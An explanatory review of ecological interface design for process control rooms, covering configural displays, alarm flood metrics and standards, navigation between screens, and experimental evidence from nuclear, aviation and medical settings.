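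A display of heart disease risk illustrates the advantage of the configural form. It shows a patient's total risk, calculated from published medical models, and how much cholesterol, blood pressure and other values each contribute. A doctor who saw only the total would know that the patient was at risk but not what to treat. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?*, an essay by one of the developers of ecological interface design, uses this example to argue that designers can show both the overall relation and the details.

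A picture helps only if the important relation stands out in it. Vicente and Rasmussen cite two studies of a puzzle about destroying a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also harm healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The diagram Gick and Holyoak gave people did not help, but Beveridge and Parkins found that a diagram designed to make the problem's critical features easy to see did help.

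### When to combine values and when to separate them

Wickens and Carswell (1995), in *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, recommend that values a person uses together in the same task or mental step should also be perceptually close. Designers can place the values side by side, show them in the same colour, or make them parts of one object. Wickens (1989), in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, examined both spacing and colour in displays of the conditions under which an aircraft stalls.

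The principle also implies that a value someone needs by itself should be shown separately, because neighbouring values get in the way. In DURESS, the operator constantly compares inflow with outflow, so the two belong in one figure. Whether a pump is on or off is a separate question, so a label on the pump can show it.

Allsop and colleagues explain that keeping every reading separate lets trained operators combine readings in any way they need, including ways the designer never thought of. But combining them takes attention. In the team's experiment, 16 people with no flying experience learned to land a simulated aircraft in poor visibility, using five separate instruments. When they also had to do a demanding memory task by ear, they moved their eyes between instruments less often and flew less accurately. The experiment had no combined display for comparison, so it does not show that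 combining the instruments would have solved the problem.

As a display combines more information, the operator may also lose sight of the actual values, a warning that Kelley gave in 1968 and that Jones, Shaheen and colleagues repeat in *Development of Advanced Direct Perception Displays for Nuclear Power Plants*. For instance, an upright funnel shows that inflow equals outflow, but not whether the level is steady at half full or just below the brim. The DURESS display avoids this problem by putting the level scale next to the funnel.

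Sensor failures are another reason to keep the individual readings visible. One bad sensor can distort the combined shape and make it look as if the process has changed. The operator then needs the separate readings to find the faulty sensor. In most cases, the safest design is probably a shape that shows how the readings relate, with each value readable inside it.

### The heat cycle of a power plant

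A nuclear plant generates electricity by boiling water, driving a turbine with the steam, condensing the steam and pumping the water back. Engineers call this the Rankine cycle and draw it as a closed loop on a graph of temperature against entropy, a quantity that rises as water takes in heat. A dome-shaped curve on the same graph shows where boiling starts and ends. The water is liquid to the left of the dome, a mixture of liquid and steam under it, and all steam to the right.

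Leo Beltracchi turned this textbook graph into an overview display that changes with the state of the plant. Water that should be liquid but is about to boil appears as a point approaching the dome. Operators can see this on the display, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island would have had to compare a pressure with a temperature and remember the boiling point.

Jones and colleagues report experiments with a display that combined the information from 35 analogue meters. Nuclear operators diagnosed disturbances almost 30% better with it than with simulated meters, even though they had never used it before. The information came from the same meters, so the improvement seems to have come from how the display related the values.

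*Evaluation of a Rankine-Cycle Display for Nuclear-Power-Plant Monitoring and Diagnosis* (Vicente, 1996) compares three displays in a test with undergraduates, graduate students and licensed operators. Each participant used separate meters, separate meters plus a graph of pressure against temperature, or a display of the heat cycle. The heat-cycle display led to more accurate detection and diagnosis than either of the others. The comparison with the pressure-temperature graph is informative because that graph can also show when water will boil and is much simpler to add to an existing control room. By the mid-1990s, some boiling water reactors already had one.

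The two reports may well draw on the same experiments, so it is safer not to count them as independent results. The 1996 paper also lists issues to settle before anyone could recommend the display for commercial plants. But Vicente and Rasmussen mention that one working plant had installed it and that its operators liked it.

### The energy of an aircraft

A pilot on approach has to manage height and speed together. The aircraft can trade one for the other, for example by diving to gain speed, but the exchange is hard to judge because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes a display based on the aircraft's energy instead. Potential and kinetic energy simply add up, and each main control has a clear effect on them. The throttle changes the total, while the control column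 shifts energy between height and speed.

Both kinds of energy can be expressed as a height:

total energy height = altitude + speed² / (2 × gravitational acceleration)

The speed term is about 250 metres at 70 metres a second and about 302 metres at 77. An aircraft at the right altitude but flying 10% too fast therefore has about 52 metres too much energy height, and the pilot should reduce thrust. If the same aircraft were also 52 metres too low, its total energy would be right, and the pilot would need only the control column to turn the extra speed into height.

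The display adds energy information to a "tunnel in the sky", a perspective view of the planned path as a tunnel that the pilot flies through. The tunnel shows the target altitude, and a second reference in the same scene shows the target total energy. A pilot who is on the path but too fast sees the aircraft in the centre of the tunnel and above the energy reference.

This is a balance of inputs, outputs and stored quantities much like the one in DURESS, but the display has no funnel. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that a cockpit has no room for another display and that the pilot has to see how energy relates to the aircraft's movement. The designers could draw the rate of energy change as an angle of flight in a view that already shows where the aircraft is going.

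The choice of variables made the drawing possible. Speed and altitude describe the aircraft correctly, but their limits form complicated shapes, which become simpler when energy is used instead. Van Paassen and colleagues advise designers to try several sets of variables, and to run simple simulations when they get stuck. They also suggest first drawing each constraint separately, in coordinates that give it a recognisable shape, and then looking for a way to overlay the drawings.

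### Acting on the object that shows the state

The first principle of ecological interface design calls for direct manipulation, which means acting on the displayed objects themselves. In DURESS, each valve has a scale with a small triangle marking its setting. The operator opens a valve by dragging its triangle with a mouse or trackball, and turns a pump on or off by clicking it.

Acting directly on the display keeps the action and its result in the same place and lets operators use practised movements. Vicente and Rasmussen use reading music to show why small visual elements should group into larger ones. A beginner reads and plays one note at a time, while an experienced musician sees a group of notes as a unit and plays it as a single movement.

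The display must show the result of an action separately from the control that the operator moves. Dragging the triangle changes the requested setting, but the real valve may be stuck. DURESS therefore shows the measured flow on a separate bar nearby. If the triangle is set to open and the flow bar is empty, the operator can see that the action has failed.

The DURESS display also falls short of its own principle. Operators can see the mass and energy balances, but they can act only on valves, pumps and heaters. They cannot drag the temperature line to 40 °C. To let them do so, an automatic controller would have to work out a combination of settings that changes the temperature without disturbing the volume. Vicente and Rasmussen considered this worth pursuing but difficult, because one component often serves several functions.

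They recommend direct manipulation "whenever possible", which van Paassen and colleagues would change to "whenever appropriate". A pilot in turbulence cannot drag a small symbol accurately, and a solid control stick still works best for flying by hand. Pilots who control the automation through the screen need another way to do it in rough air.

### Graphics, numbers, text, colour and sound

Most displays need a mixture of forms. The choice depends on what the operator has to do with the information.

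| Form | In its favour | Against it | Possible use in DURESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic | Shows relations, trends and distance from a limit at a glance | Gives only approximate values, and people may have to learn to read it | The funnels and the diagonal |
| Number | Gives an exact value that people can record or read out to a colleague | Leaves the reader to make comparisons, and is hard to follow when it changes quickly | The temperature, next to its scale |
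| Text | Can name things, give reasons and state instructions | Takes time to read | "ON" on a pump, or a note that a sensor is out of service |
| Colour | Makes items easy to find and group | Only a few colours are easy to tell apart, and some people cannot distinguish red from green | One colour for each feedwater stream |
| Sound | Reaches people who are looking elsewhere | Fades at once, and several sounds together are confusing | A warning that a reservoir is about to overflow |

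The research behind these choices is uneven. Vicente and Rasmussen dealt only with visual displays, partly because there was so little work on the other senses. The effects of a form can also be hard to predict. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* (Ma, Li and Zuo, 2024) reviews two experiments by Schewe and colleagues on car speedometers designed by the ecological method. Drivers controlled their speed more accurately with a flat version and kept to their lane more accurately with a three-dimensional one. An analysis of the work domain would not have shown which to use, so the designers had to test them.

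### How the form can mislead

**Something stands out but means nothing.** People tend to assume that whatever is prominent is important. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, whose subjects overlooked causes missing from a diagram, also found that people judged the same cause more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. The octagon carries a similar risk because its outline depends partly on the order in which the designer placed the values around it. If that order is arbitrary, some of the patterns operators notice are arbitrary too.

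A prominent feature can also be accurate for one purpose and misleading for another. Mathematics teachers show the whole numbers as evenly spaced marks on a line, which works well until pupils meet fractions and decimals. Vicente and Rasmussen cite research in which children concluded from the line that there were no numbers between two adjacent marks, or at most one.

**Familiar diagrams can hide how subsystems affect each other.** Designers often start with diagrams of pipes and wiring because operators and technicians already know them, then add colour and animation. The result looks modern and needs little explanation, but it may still show only how the parts connect. When a display does not show that two subsystems affect each other, operators tend to treat them as independent, especially if they are far apart. For example, a pipe diagram of DURESS would not show that filling a reservoir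 can cool it.

**People forget what the display omits.** Fischhoff and his colleagues called this "out of sight, out of mind", and experts did it too. An empty scale can remind the operator of a quantity that no sensor measures. When a sensor fails, its reading should visibly disappear rather than freeze at the last value.

**The display covers up what people need to see.** This matters most when graphics are overlaid on the real world. Ma and colleagues warn that large or cluttered images projected onto a car's windscreen can distract the driver and interfere with the view of the road. But if the images are too sparse, drivers find them unclear and unhelpful.

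The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Information Systems Design* (2000) points out that displays that appeal to engineers may not suit the people who operate and maintain a plant, and that a badly designed display can worsen performance. Operators reading a row of meters have to work out the relations between the readings themselves. If a display shows those relations directly, they have to trust that the designer got them right.

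### No standard look

*What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* argues that the question in its title has no single answer, because different constraints need different pictures. People sometimes think that an ecological interface must have funnels and diagonals, or at least unusual geometric graphics, because DURESS is the standard example. But the essay shows four ecological interfaces that have almost nothing in common visually: DURESS, the aircraft energy display, the heart risk display and a military display that shows the ratio of forces on each side. Ecological displays for air traffic control look different again, with regions of safe and unsafe headings and speeds.

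To tell whether an interface is ecological, a reviewer has to pick out a visual feature, identify the constraint it represents, and check that the feature changes whenever the state of that constraint changes. The reviewer can't judge this by style, because a plain graph with one boundary line may pass the test and a dashboard full of dials and polygons may fail it.

Sources also disagree about whether a display should match how operators already think. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's document, designers have to find formats that correspond to operators' mental models, meaning their ideas of how the plant works. According to the essay, an ecological display should shape those ideas instead of matching them. Its example is the aircraft energy display, which came from engineers' work on autopilots. Most pilots doubted that the display would help.

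A display that matches what operators already believe is easier to learn, but it also preserves any mistakes in those beliefs. At Three Mile Island, a display built around the crew's understanding would have given the pressurizer level even more prominence. The results with the heat-cycle display suggest that an unfamiliar picture need not seriously hinder trained operators. But where their understanding is sound, there is little reason to replace a format they know. Van Paassen and colleagues usually start by trying to add the missing constraints to an existing display, which saves space and lets pilots keep using their training.

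## Arranging many screens and directing attention

The DURESS display fits on one screen because the plant has only two reservoirs. If a company ran 40 such plants from one control room, with one screen per plant, an operator with two monitors would see only two plants at a time, and a fault could develop unseen in any of the other 38.

The keyhole problem is that the operator sees a large system through a small window. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) illustrates it with a thought experiment in which a person tries to walk around wearing goggles that block everything except a few degrees straight ahead. This is hard because people normally use peripheral vision and hearing to know where to look next.

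The instruments in older control rooms were crude, but each had a fixed place, so an operator could glance along the wall and notice a change. When computer screens replaced the wall, operators gained a huge number of displays but could no longer spot changes at a glance. Woods and colleagues found that people with flexible computer systems often try to regain this ability by keeping each kind of data in one position.

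The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* reports that operators at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, described similar trouble. The index pages of their control software list programs alphabetically, including obsolete ones. A console window holds at most five plots. Data on some of the magnets that steer the beam are on a separate website.

### Connecting one view to the next

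David Woods introduced visual momentum in 1984, borrowing the term from film, where viewers may or may not be able to follow a cut. In an interface, it is the degree to which one view helps the user find and read the next. *Visual Momentum Redux* (Bennett and Flach, 2012) applies the concept to moves between screens, within a screen and within a single display. Designers can increase visual momentum in several ways, though each can fail.

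The most common arrangement is a permanent overview. For the 40 plants, this could be a wall screen with a small tile for each, showing its funnels and whether it is meeting its goals. The ACORN guide has two levels of display: overviews that the whole crew can see, which the operators call "comfort displays", and screens for particular tasks. It limits the overviews to critical information that people can take in at a glance. But an overview doesn't reveal faults that leave the quantities it shows unchanged, and it becomes cluttered if every team adds its own favourite reading. It also stops helping when the detailed view is magnified too much relative to the overview. For maps, a common rule of thumb puts the limit at about 25 to 30 times, beyond which people need an intermediate view.

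Overlap means that neighbouring views share some content. The screen for reservoir 1 could include the feedwater streams it shares with reservoir 2, so an operator who switches screens sees something familiar and is reminded of the connection. Views can also overlap in time. Fermilab operators wanted to compare old and new data on a plot, but complained that refreshing it erases the old data unless they know about a hidden button. Overlap takes up screen space, and two copies of a reading that update at different moments may show different values.

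Landmarks are features that keep the same place and appearance, such as a header or a "home" button. The ACORN guide requires navigation that stays visible on every page and a cue that shows users where they are. But if all 40 plant screens look alike, an operator may adjust plant 14 thinking it is plant 15, so each screen also needs a prominent name or another distinguishing mark.

With linked highlighting, selecting an item in one view marks it in all the others. Clicking a pump on the overview could light up its flow on a trend graph and its entry in the maintenance log. This works only if every database identifies the pump the same way. If one doesn't, its data on the pump won't be highlighted and will appear not to exist.

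Drill-down lets users go from a summary to the source readings. At Fermilab, a single indicator can show whether all the conditions for running a beamline hold, and the ACORN guide requires a way to inspect the data behind any such indicator. Moving one level should take one action. But people drill down only when they already suspect a problem, so they have no reason to check behind a green summary, even if the sensor feeding it has failed.

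Evidence on how such arrangements affect attention is limited. Lee and Jung (2025), in *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time*, tested an ecological interface for nuclear accidents with a main screen and four subordinate ones. Sixteen engineering students answered questions while wearing eye-tracking glasses. When their gaze spread more widely, they took longer to answer (a correlation of 0.595 over 240 trials). Searching may have slowed their answers, but taking longer to answer also gives the eyes more time to wander, and the experiment did not compare layouts.

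### What deserves an alarm

An alarm can reach operators who are looking at another screen, which partly offsets the keyhole effect, but it also interrupts them. The ACORN guide therefore reserves alarms for abnormal conditions that need timely action, and requires each alarm to have a defined response and enough time to carry it out. A designer can apply this by asking what the operator should do and by when, and omitting the alarm if nobody can answer.

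Operators may want to know about a condition even when it doesn't call for timely action. Outdoor temperature, for example, affects how some of Fermilab's magnets bend the beam, and operators have to work out for themselves that the weather may explain a poor reading. The ACORN guide includes such notifications in its alarm rules, although they fit poorly with its rule about timely action. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), an industry guide usually known as EEMUA 191, separates alerts, events and prompts from alarms. A weather notice would fit better as an alert, shown without a siren.

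An alarm message should help the operator start responding. The ACORN guide recommends putting plain language first and the error code second, and including the data that triggered the alarm and a live indication of any time limit. For example, "Reservoir 1 will run dry in 4 minutes" is more useful than "LT-101 LL".

Alarm priorities should reflect the consequences of doing nothing and the time left to act. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high. If many more are high, either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities badly. A common mistake is to give a fault and all its effects similar priority, which leaves the operator to work out which alarm points to the cause.

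Poor alarm design can contribute to deaths. On 22 January 2018, a blowout and fire at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma killed five workers. According to exida, a safety consultancy, the US Chemical Safety Board listed among the contributing factors that there was no alarm policy, no review of which alarms were needed, and no alarms that adapted to the state of the operation.

### How many alarms are too many

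Most industrial targets come from EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre lists these figures for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for a day or so | Fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

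An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At the target average alarm rate, an operator has about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond.

These figures come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. A fourth edition of EEMUA 191 appeared in 2024, so anyone setting targets should check these figures against it. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. They are reasonable starting points, but the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries and smaller plants to adjust them.

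Many plants far exceed the recommended alarm rates. Chemical Engineering reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in chemical processing, and even 1,000 a day averages about seven every ten minutes. Operators may cope with ten in ten minutes for a short time, according to the magazine, but only if the alarms are simple.

### A flood in DURESS

Suppose the pump in stream A stops. Both reservoirs lose part of their inflow, so their levels fall. The heaters keep running while less cold water arrives, so the temperatures rise. The designer has put alarms on every flow, level and temperature without asking what each is for.

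| Minute | New alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pump A stopped; main flow low; main flow very low; both branch flows low | 5 |
| 3 | Reservoir 1 level low, temperature high | 7 |
| 4 | Reservoir 2 level low, temperature high | 9 |
| 6 | Reservoir 1 level very low, temperature very high | 11 |
| 8 | Reservoir 2 level very low, temperature very high | 13 |

The eleventh alarm starts the flood at minute 6. If no more alarms occur, the flood ends just after minute 14, when only four alarms have occurred in the previous ten minutes. Yet if these were the only alarms in an eight-hour shift, the average would be 0.27 alarms every ten minutes, well within the target. The average alarm rate is therefore a poor measure of how an alarm system behaves in an emergency, which is when operators need it.

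The designer can now go through the list and ask what response each alarm calls for:

1. The four flow alarms add nothing once the operator knows the pump has stopped. The control system can suppress them while the pump is off and group the readings under the pump alarm.
2. "Temperature very high" calls for the same response as "temperature high", which is to turn down the heater. The designer can remove it for both reservoirs.
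3. "Level low" means bringing in more water from stream B. "Level very low" means switching off the heater before it damages an empty reservoir. These are different actions, so both alarms stay, and the second gets the higher priority.

That leaves seven alarms. An operator who responds to the first low level quickly enough will prevent the two "very low" alarms, leaving five.

Suppression also carries risk, because a false "pump stopped" signal will suppress the flow alarms just when the operator needs them. The signal should therefore come from a sensor on the pump, and suppressed alarms should stay visible on a separate list and return when the pump restarts.

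Operators can also silence a nuisance alarm, which the industry calls shelving. The IChemE Safety Centre's definition of shelving includes a safeguard such as a time limit. At Fermilab, operators bypass alarms to suit particular experiments and have to remember which ones, so some keep personal lists. One operator forgot a bypassed alarm and remembered it only after noticing something irregular in the system. In the worst case, forgetting one can bring down the beam. The interviewers recommended customisable alarms, so that the system keeps track of the special settings.

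### Finding what matters

Floods are one form of data overload. Woods and colleagues describe the problem in three ways: too much on the screen, too much work for the time available, or difficulty telling which data matter. They concentrate on the third, because the meaning of a reading depends on its context. For example, low flow in stream A is normal when the pump is off but worrying when it is on. A lack of change can also matter, as when a temperature stays level after the operator turns up the heater.

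People can be very good at spotting unusual patterns, even on crude displays. In August 1977 Jerry Ehman was reading a printout from an Ohio radio telescope that was searching for signals from other civilisations. Each of its 50 columns represented a channel, and each character showed how strong the signal was above the background. Ehman noticed the sequence 6, E, Q, U, J, 5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The printout showed the background mostly as blanks or low values and placed the channels side by side, so an expert could spot a pattern without knowing in advance exactly what it would look like.

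The usual remedies for overload don't account for how a reading's importance depends on context. The simplest is to delete readings or move them to secondary screens. But a reading that rarely matters may be the crucial one today, and if it has been moved, users won't see it unless they navigate to it. Giving each reading a fixed level of importance has the same flaw. Users can call up hidden data, as developers often point out, but only if they realise they need it.

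A summary keeps more of the data within reach, but whoever writes it decides beforehand which differences to drop. AI-written summaries have the same problem. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts and found that most of the ten models made the findings sound more general than they were, even when told to be accurate. Newer models have replaced those ten and may do better. In a control room, a summary with this fault might say "stream A is stable" when the stream was stable only while one valve stayed shut. Linking each statement to the readings behind it lets an operator check it, but as with other forms of drill-down, the operator needs a reason to look.

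The third remedy is to let a machine choose what needs attention. Early diagnostic programs relied on people to pick out the significant findings. When developers connected the programs to live sensors in the 1980s, the programs processed every change and became overloaded. The developers had to add a layer that used a model of what was acting on the process to detect unexpected changes. Today's AI systems can take in far more context, but they still need to receive it. Without information about a maintenance job, a system may flag a valve that a technician closed on purpose. The operator also has one more source to check, often at the busiest moment.

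Woods and colleagues recommend organising the data before selecting from it, and using selection to emphasise some items without removing the rest. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for.

### When the highlight is wrong

Automated highlighting seems to fit that advice, since everything stays on the screen. Experiments show that it can still change what people see.

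Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, had 47 people without medical training look for targets hidden in visual noise, a task resembling the search for tumours in X-rays. For some of them, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, the marks showed possible locations and improved performance overall, but people with marks missed unmarked targets more often than people without marks. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people with marks looked at less of the image. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was, and neither helped nor did significant harm.

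*Target Cuing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) found a similar drawback in a simulated military search. Cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew attention away from a more important, unexpected target that had no cue. This is a serious concern for control rooms, because highlighting is most likely to miss faults that nobody anticipated.

The drawbacks of directing attention don't always outweigh the benefits. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported early results from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 80,000 women. An AI system scored each scan, decided whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. Radiologists using it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading by two radiologists, and did 44% fewer readings. Later results showed no increase in cancers that surfaced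 between screenings, where a harmful rise in missed cancers would probably appear. The trial tested the scoring, reader allocation and marks together, so it can't isolate the effect of the marks. The results also may not apply to plant operators, because radiologists search for a known disease in a standard image, while an operator may face a fault that no one has labelled.

In a control room, it makes sense to show which data the highlighter has examined, so that operators do not assume an unmarked area is safe. Designers should also test the highlighter with important items left unmarked, because its average accuracy does not measure how much less people search for themselves when they use it.

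### What style guides can settle

Control room screens built by many developers over many years become inconsistent unless somebody writes down common rules. The main public reference for nuclear plants is NUREG-0700, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its fourth revision has 15 sections, covering basic elements such as information displays as well as whole systems such as alarms. NRC staff can use it to review either a finished interface or a project's own style guide. Under its guidance, shared overviews should direct operators to more detailed information elsewhere, and individuals should not be able to change them.

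The ACORN guide adapts this sort of guidance to one laboratory and draws on interviews with 15 control room operators. The 2025 revision leaves the alarm hierarchy, prioritization logic and alarm appearance for later, so a developer could follow every alarm rule in it and still produce the DURESS flood. But it requires tests with real operators in simulated upsets before an alarm system goes into use, which should expose such a flood.

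A style guide also can't give operators an understanding of the system. Every operator interviewed said they relied mainly on experience from the job to interpret what the control system showed. Consistent colours and menus would make the screens easier to learn, but would not show how one machine affects another.

The interviews also showed a conflict between consistency and flexibility. One operator wanted custom pages because almost every unusual problem needs a different combination of data, but custom pages add to the clutter that operators already complain about. The researchers recommend allowing custom pages, with a mandatory quality review.

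## When an ecological display is worth building

An ecological display usually costs more than a conventional one, because someone has to analyse the work domain, design new graphics and teach operators to read them. Since about 1990, researchers have been testing whether operators perform better with ecological displays, mostly in simulators and without AI advice. The results favour these displays for only some kinds of work.

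### The first test on DURESS

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) compared two displays for DURESS, a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. One showed only the plant's goals and component settings. The other also showed the functional levels in between, including the mass and energy balances.

Participants were either experts in the theory of heat and fluid flow or novices. They watched the plant run for 25 to 30 seconds, then diagnosed its state and recalled the final value of each variable. In normal trials the plant worked properly, in fault trials it had one fault, and in random trials its variables did not follow the laws of physics.

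The random trials follow a method from research on expertise. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, because their memory depends on understanding the position. If people remember the state of a plant in the same way, they should remember it less well when its behaviour makes no physical sense.

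Participants had no training in diagnosis, received no feedback, and did not know which faults to expect or how often. This was meant to make them reason about the plant instead of recognising familiar patterns.

Vicente and Rasmussen report that people diagnosed the plant better with the fuller display, though mainly the experts benefited. People who diagnosed accurately also tended to remember the functional variables accurately, but memory for valve settings and other physical variables was not significantly related to diagnosis. The fuller display improved memory for the functional variables when the plant obeyed physics. Memory was worse in the random trials, although the display looked the same, so its appearance alone cannot explain the improvement.

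The experiment supports showing the functional levels to people who understand the physics. It gives less reason to expect a benefit for operators without that background. None of the participants had to control the plant. The fuller display also contained more information, so showing the same balances as plain numbers might have helped just as much.

### Six months of practice

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente next studied long-term use of such a display. In the six-month experiment described in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, participants ran DURESS II, an interactive version of the plant, with either an ecological display or a more traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. They started the plant up, tuned it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end, they switched displays.

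The participants were students who received no training beforehand, so they had to discover how the plant worked while using the display. According to *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019), students with the ecological display came to organise their knowledge around the plant's functions and goals, but some learned only superficially because they did not think about what the display showed them.

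The researchers inferred this knowledge partly from "control recipes", in which students wrote down how they controlled the plant. Hindsight can bias these accounts, since people may describe a tidier method than the one they used. Still, the study lasted six months, far longer than most display experiments, and it shows that daily use of an ecological display does not guarantee a deep understanding of the plant.

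### Licensed nuclear operators

The most realistic test in a nuclear setting took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes the test, which used six licensed crews from a plant identical to the simulated one. The paper by Burns, Jamieson and colleagues mentioned earlier reported situation awareness results from the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

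The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the turbine operator in each crew. Every crew used three types of display:

- computer versions of the plant's original wall panels
- an improved version of these, to which process experts had added small trend graphs and some combined graphics
- the ecological displays, with the original type filling in for the parts of the plant they did not cover

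After seven hours of training, each crew worked through six scenarios over two days. Plant procedures could resolve only three of them. The researchers scored the first five to ten minutes of each scenario, before any alarm sounded, separately from the 30 to 40 minutes that followed. A process expert watched and awarded up to three points for each desirable action on a list drawn up in advance.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage only for noticing a problem before the first alarm when no procedure covered it. In other situations, the choice of display made little difference. This pattern accounted for 12% of the variation in scores after adjustment for workload.

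Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to continue after the alarm. They suggest that by then operators were partly carrying out actions they already knew. The designers had also kept the old way of operating the controls, so the ecological displays offered no new support for taking action.

With six crews, each display had only six scores in the decisive situation, which is weak evidence for redesigning a control room. But the participants were professionals, the comparison included a good conventional display, and the advantage appeared in the kind of event the method is meant for. Early detection is also valuable because it gives a crew time to act before a small deviation becomes a major disturbance.

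Studies in other industries provide some support. Lau and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jamieson with professional operators in a full-scope petrochemical simulator, which agreed with many of the laboratory findings. They also cite Burns's experiments with university students on a simulated fossil-fuel power plant. Those experiments compared ecological displays with one another, so the results help designers arrange and connect such displays but do not show that they outperform conventional ones.

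### Landing a helicopter on a ship

*Ecological design of augmentation improves helicopter ship landing maneuvers* (Morice, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 16 people with no flying experience had to land a simulated helicopter quickly but gently on a ship that rose and fell with the waves.

The researchers tried two visual aids. One showed the part of the deck that the cockpit hid from view. The other, a gauge designed by the ecological method, showed how quickly the time to contact was shrinking.

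Suppose the helicopter is 100 metres from the deck and approaching at 10 metres a second. At that speed it would arrive in 10 seconds, which is its time to contact. If it slows by half a metre a second every second, then after 10 seconds it is 25 metres away and moving at 5 metres a second, so the time to contact is 5 seconds. The time to contact has fallen by half a second for each second that passed, and keeping to that rate brings the helicopter to a stop just as it reaches the deck. The gauge shows the actual rate against this ideal, because novices find it hard to judge how the two compare from the view outside.

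With the gauge, participants landed sooner, controlled the helicopter better and became more sensitive to changes in this rate. The result suggests that a designer can help people by finding the one variable that matters for a task. But participants in the simulator controlled only the helicopter's movement along a fixed path, and nothing broke down. The experiment therefore does not show whether the gauge would help a trained pilot in an emergency.

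Ecological displays may help less with diagnosing faults in aircraft than in power plants. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that after a mechanical failure, pilots typically reconfigure the aircraft, manage what still works and find somewhere to land, leaving detailed diagnosis to mechanics. The displays they designed mostly help pilots and controllers plan and steer.

### When anaesthetists missed a blood loss

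*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 16 studies of new patient monitors, some of them ecological. With the new monitors, clinicians were faster to detect changes or respond in 12 studies, and were more accurate or treated patients more efficiently in 10.

One of the failures was an ecological display that Jungk and colleagues tested in 2000. It combined 35 variables from the patient monitor, the ventilator and the infusion pumps. The colours of a star in the middle showed a computer's assessment of the patient's breathing, oxygen supply and circulation.

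Sixteen anaesthetists treated a simulated patient, some with ordinary monitors alone and others with the ecological display as well. Everyone with only the ordinary monitors recognised that the patient was losing blood, but three of those who also had the ecological display did not.

Eye tracking showed that participants often turned to the new display when a critical incident was developing, and eight did not use the ordinary patient monitor when the new display was available. Keeping the old display in the room is a weak safeguard if people stop looking at it. Participants took little interest in some parts of the new display, such as temperature and fluid management.

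Jungk and colleagues interviewed anaesthetists and redesigned the display. They gave priority to the items people had looked at most, and removed the star and the temperature and fluid sections. They added gauges and, in the centre, four coloured bar charts that each showed how far one group of variables had moved above or below normal.

Eight other anaesthetists then repeated the test. All of them recognised the blood loss, though one missed a leak in the cuff that seals the breathing tube. They identified both incidents faster than the first experiment's control group had. But the second test had no control group, and the researchers had changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change helped or whether these eight were better at the task. Designers should test with real users early, because a display can contain the necessary information and still direct attention badly.

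An earlier experiment by Jungk and colleagues shows that the choice of measure can determine which display seems better. Twenty anaesthetists adjusted sliders to keep a simulated patient's blood pressure and other values within range. They succeeded more often with an ecological display than with trend graphs, but worked faster and made fewer adjustments with the graphs. The researchers concluded that the graphs were better and thought familiarity might explain the result. A hospital could reasonably care more about how often the patient's values ended up within range.

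Results from nursing are similarly mixed. In 1997, Effken and colleagues had six experienced nurses and six student nurses treat a simulated patient. Both groups started treatment sooner, used fewer drugs and kept the patient within range for longer with ecological displays than with strip charts. In 2008, Effken's team tested an ecological display for managing oxygen with 32 intensive care nurses. They found no significant difference between this display and simple bar charts in how soon the nurses began treatment or how hard they found the work.

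### Clear pictures from bad sensors

When a faulty sensor distorts a figure on an ecological display, operators may believe the figure because it looks clear and complete. Experiments suggest that this risk depends on the type of sensor fault.

Sensor noise seems manageable. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the random error in some of the sensors of a later version of DURESS. At every level of noise, participants with the ecological display reached their targets faster than those without it and kept the plant steadier, with fewer and shorter swings around the targets. St-Cyr (2006), in *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design*, had earlier studied the same problem using a comparison display with one indicator per sensor. This is a weak comparison because operators have to combine all the noisy readings themselves.

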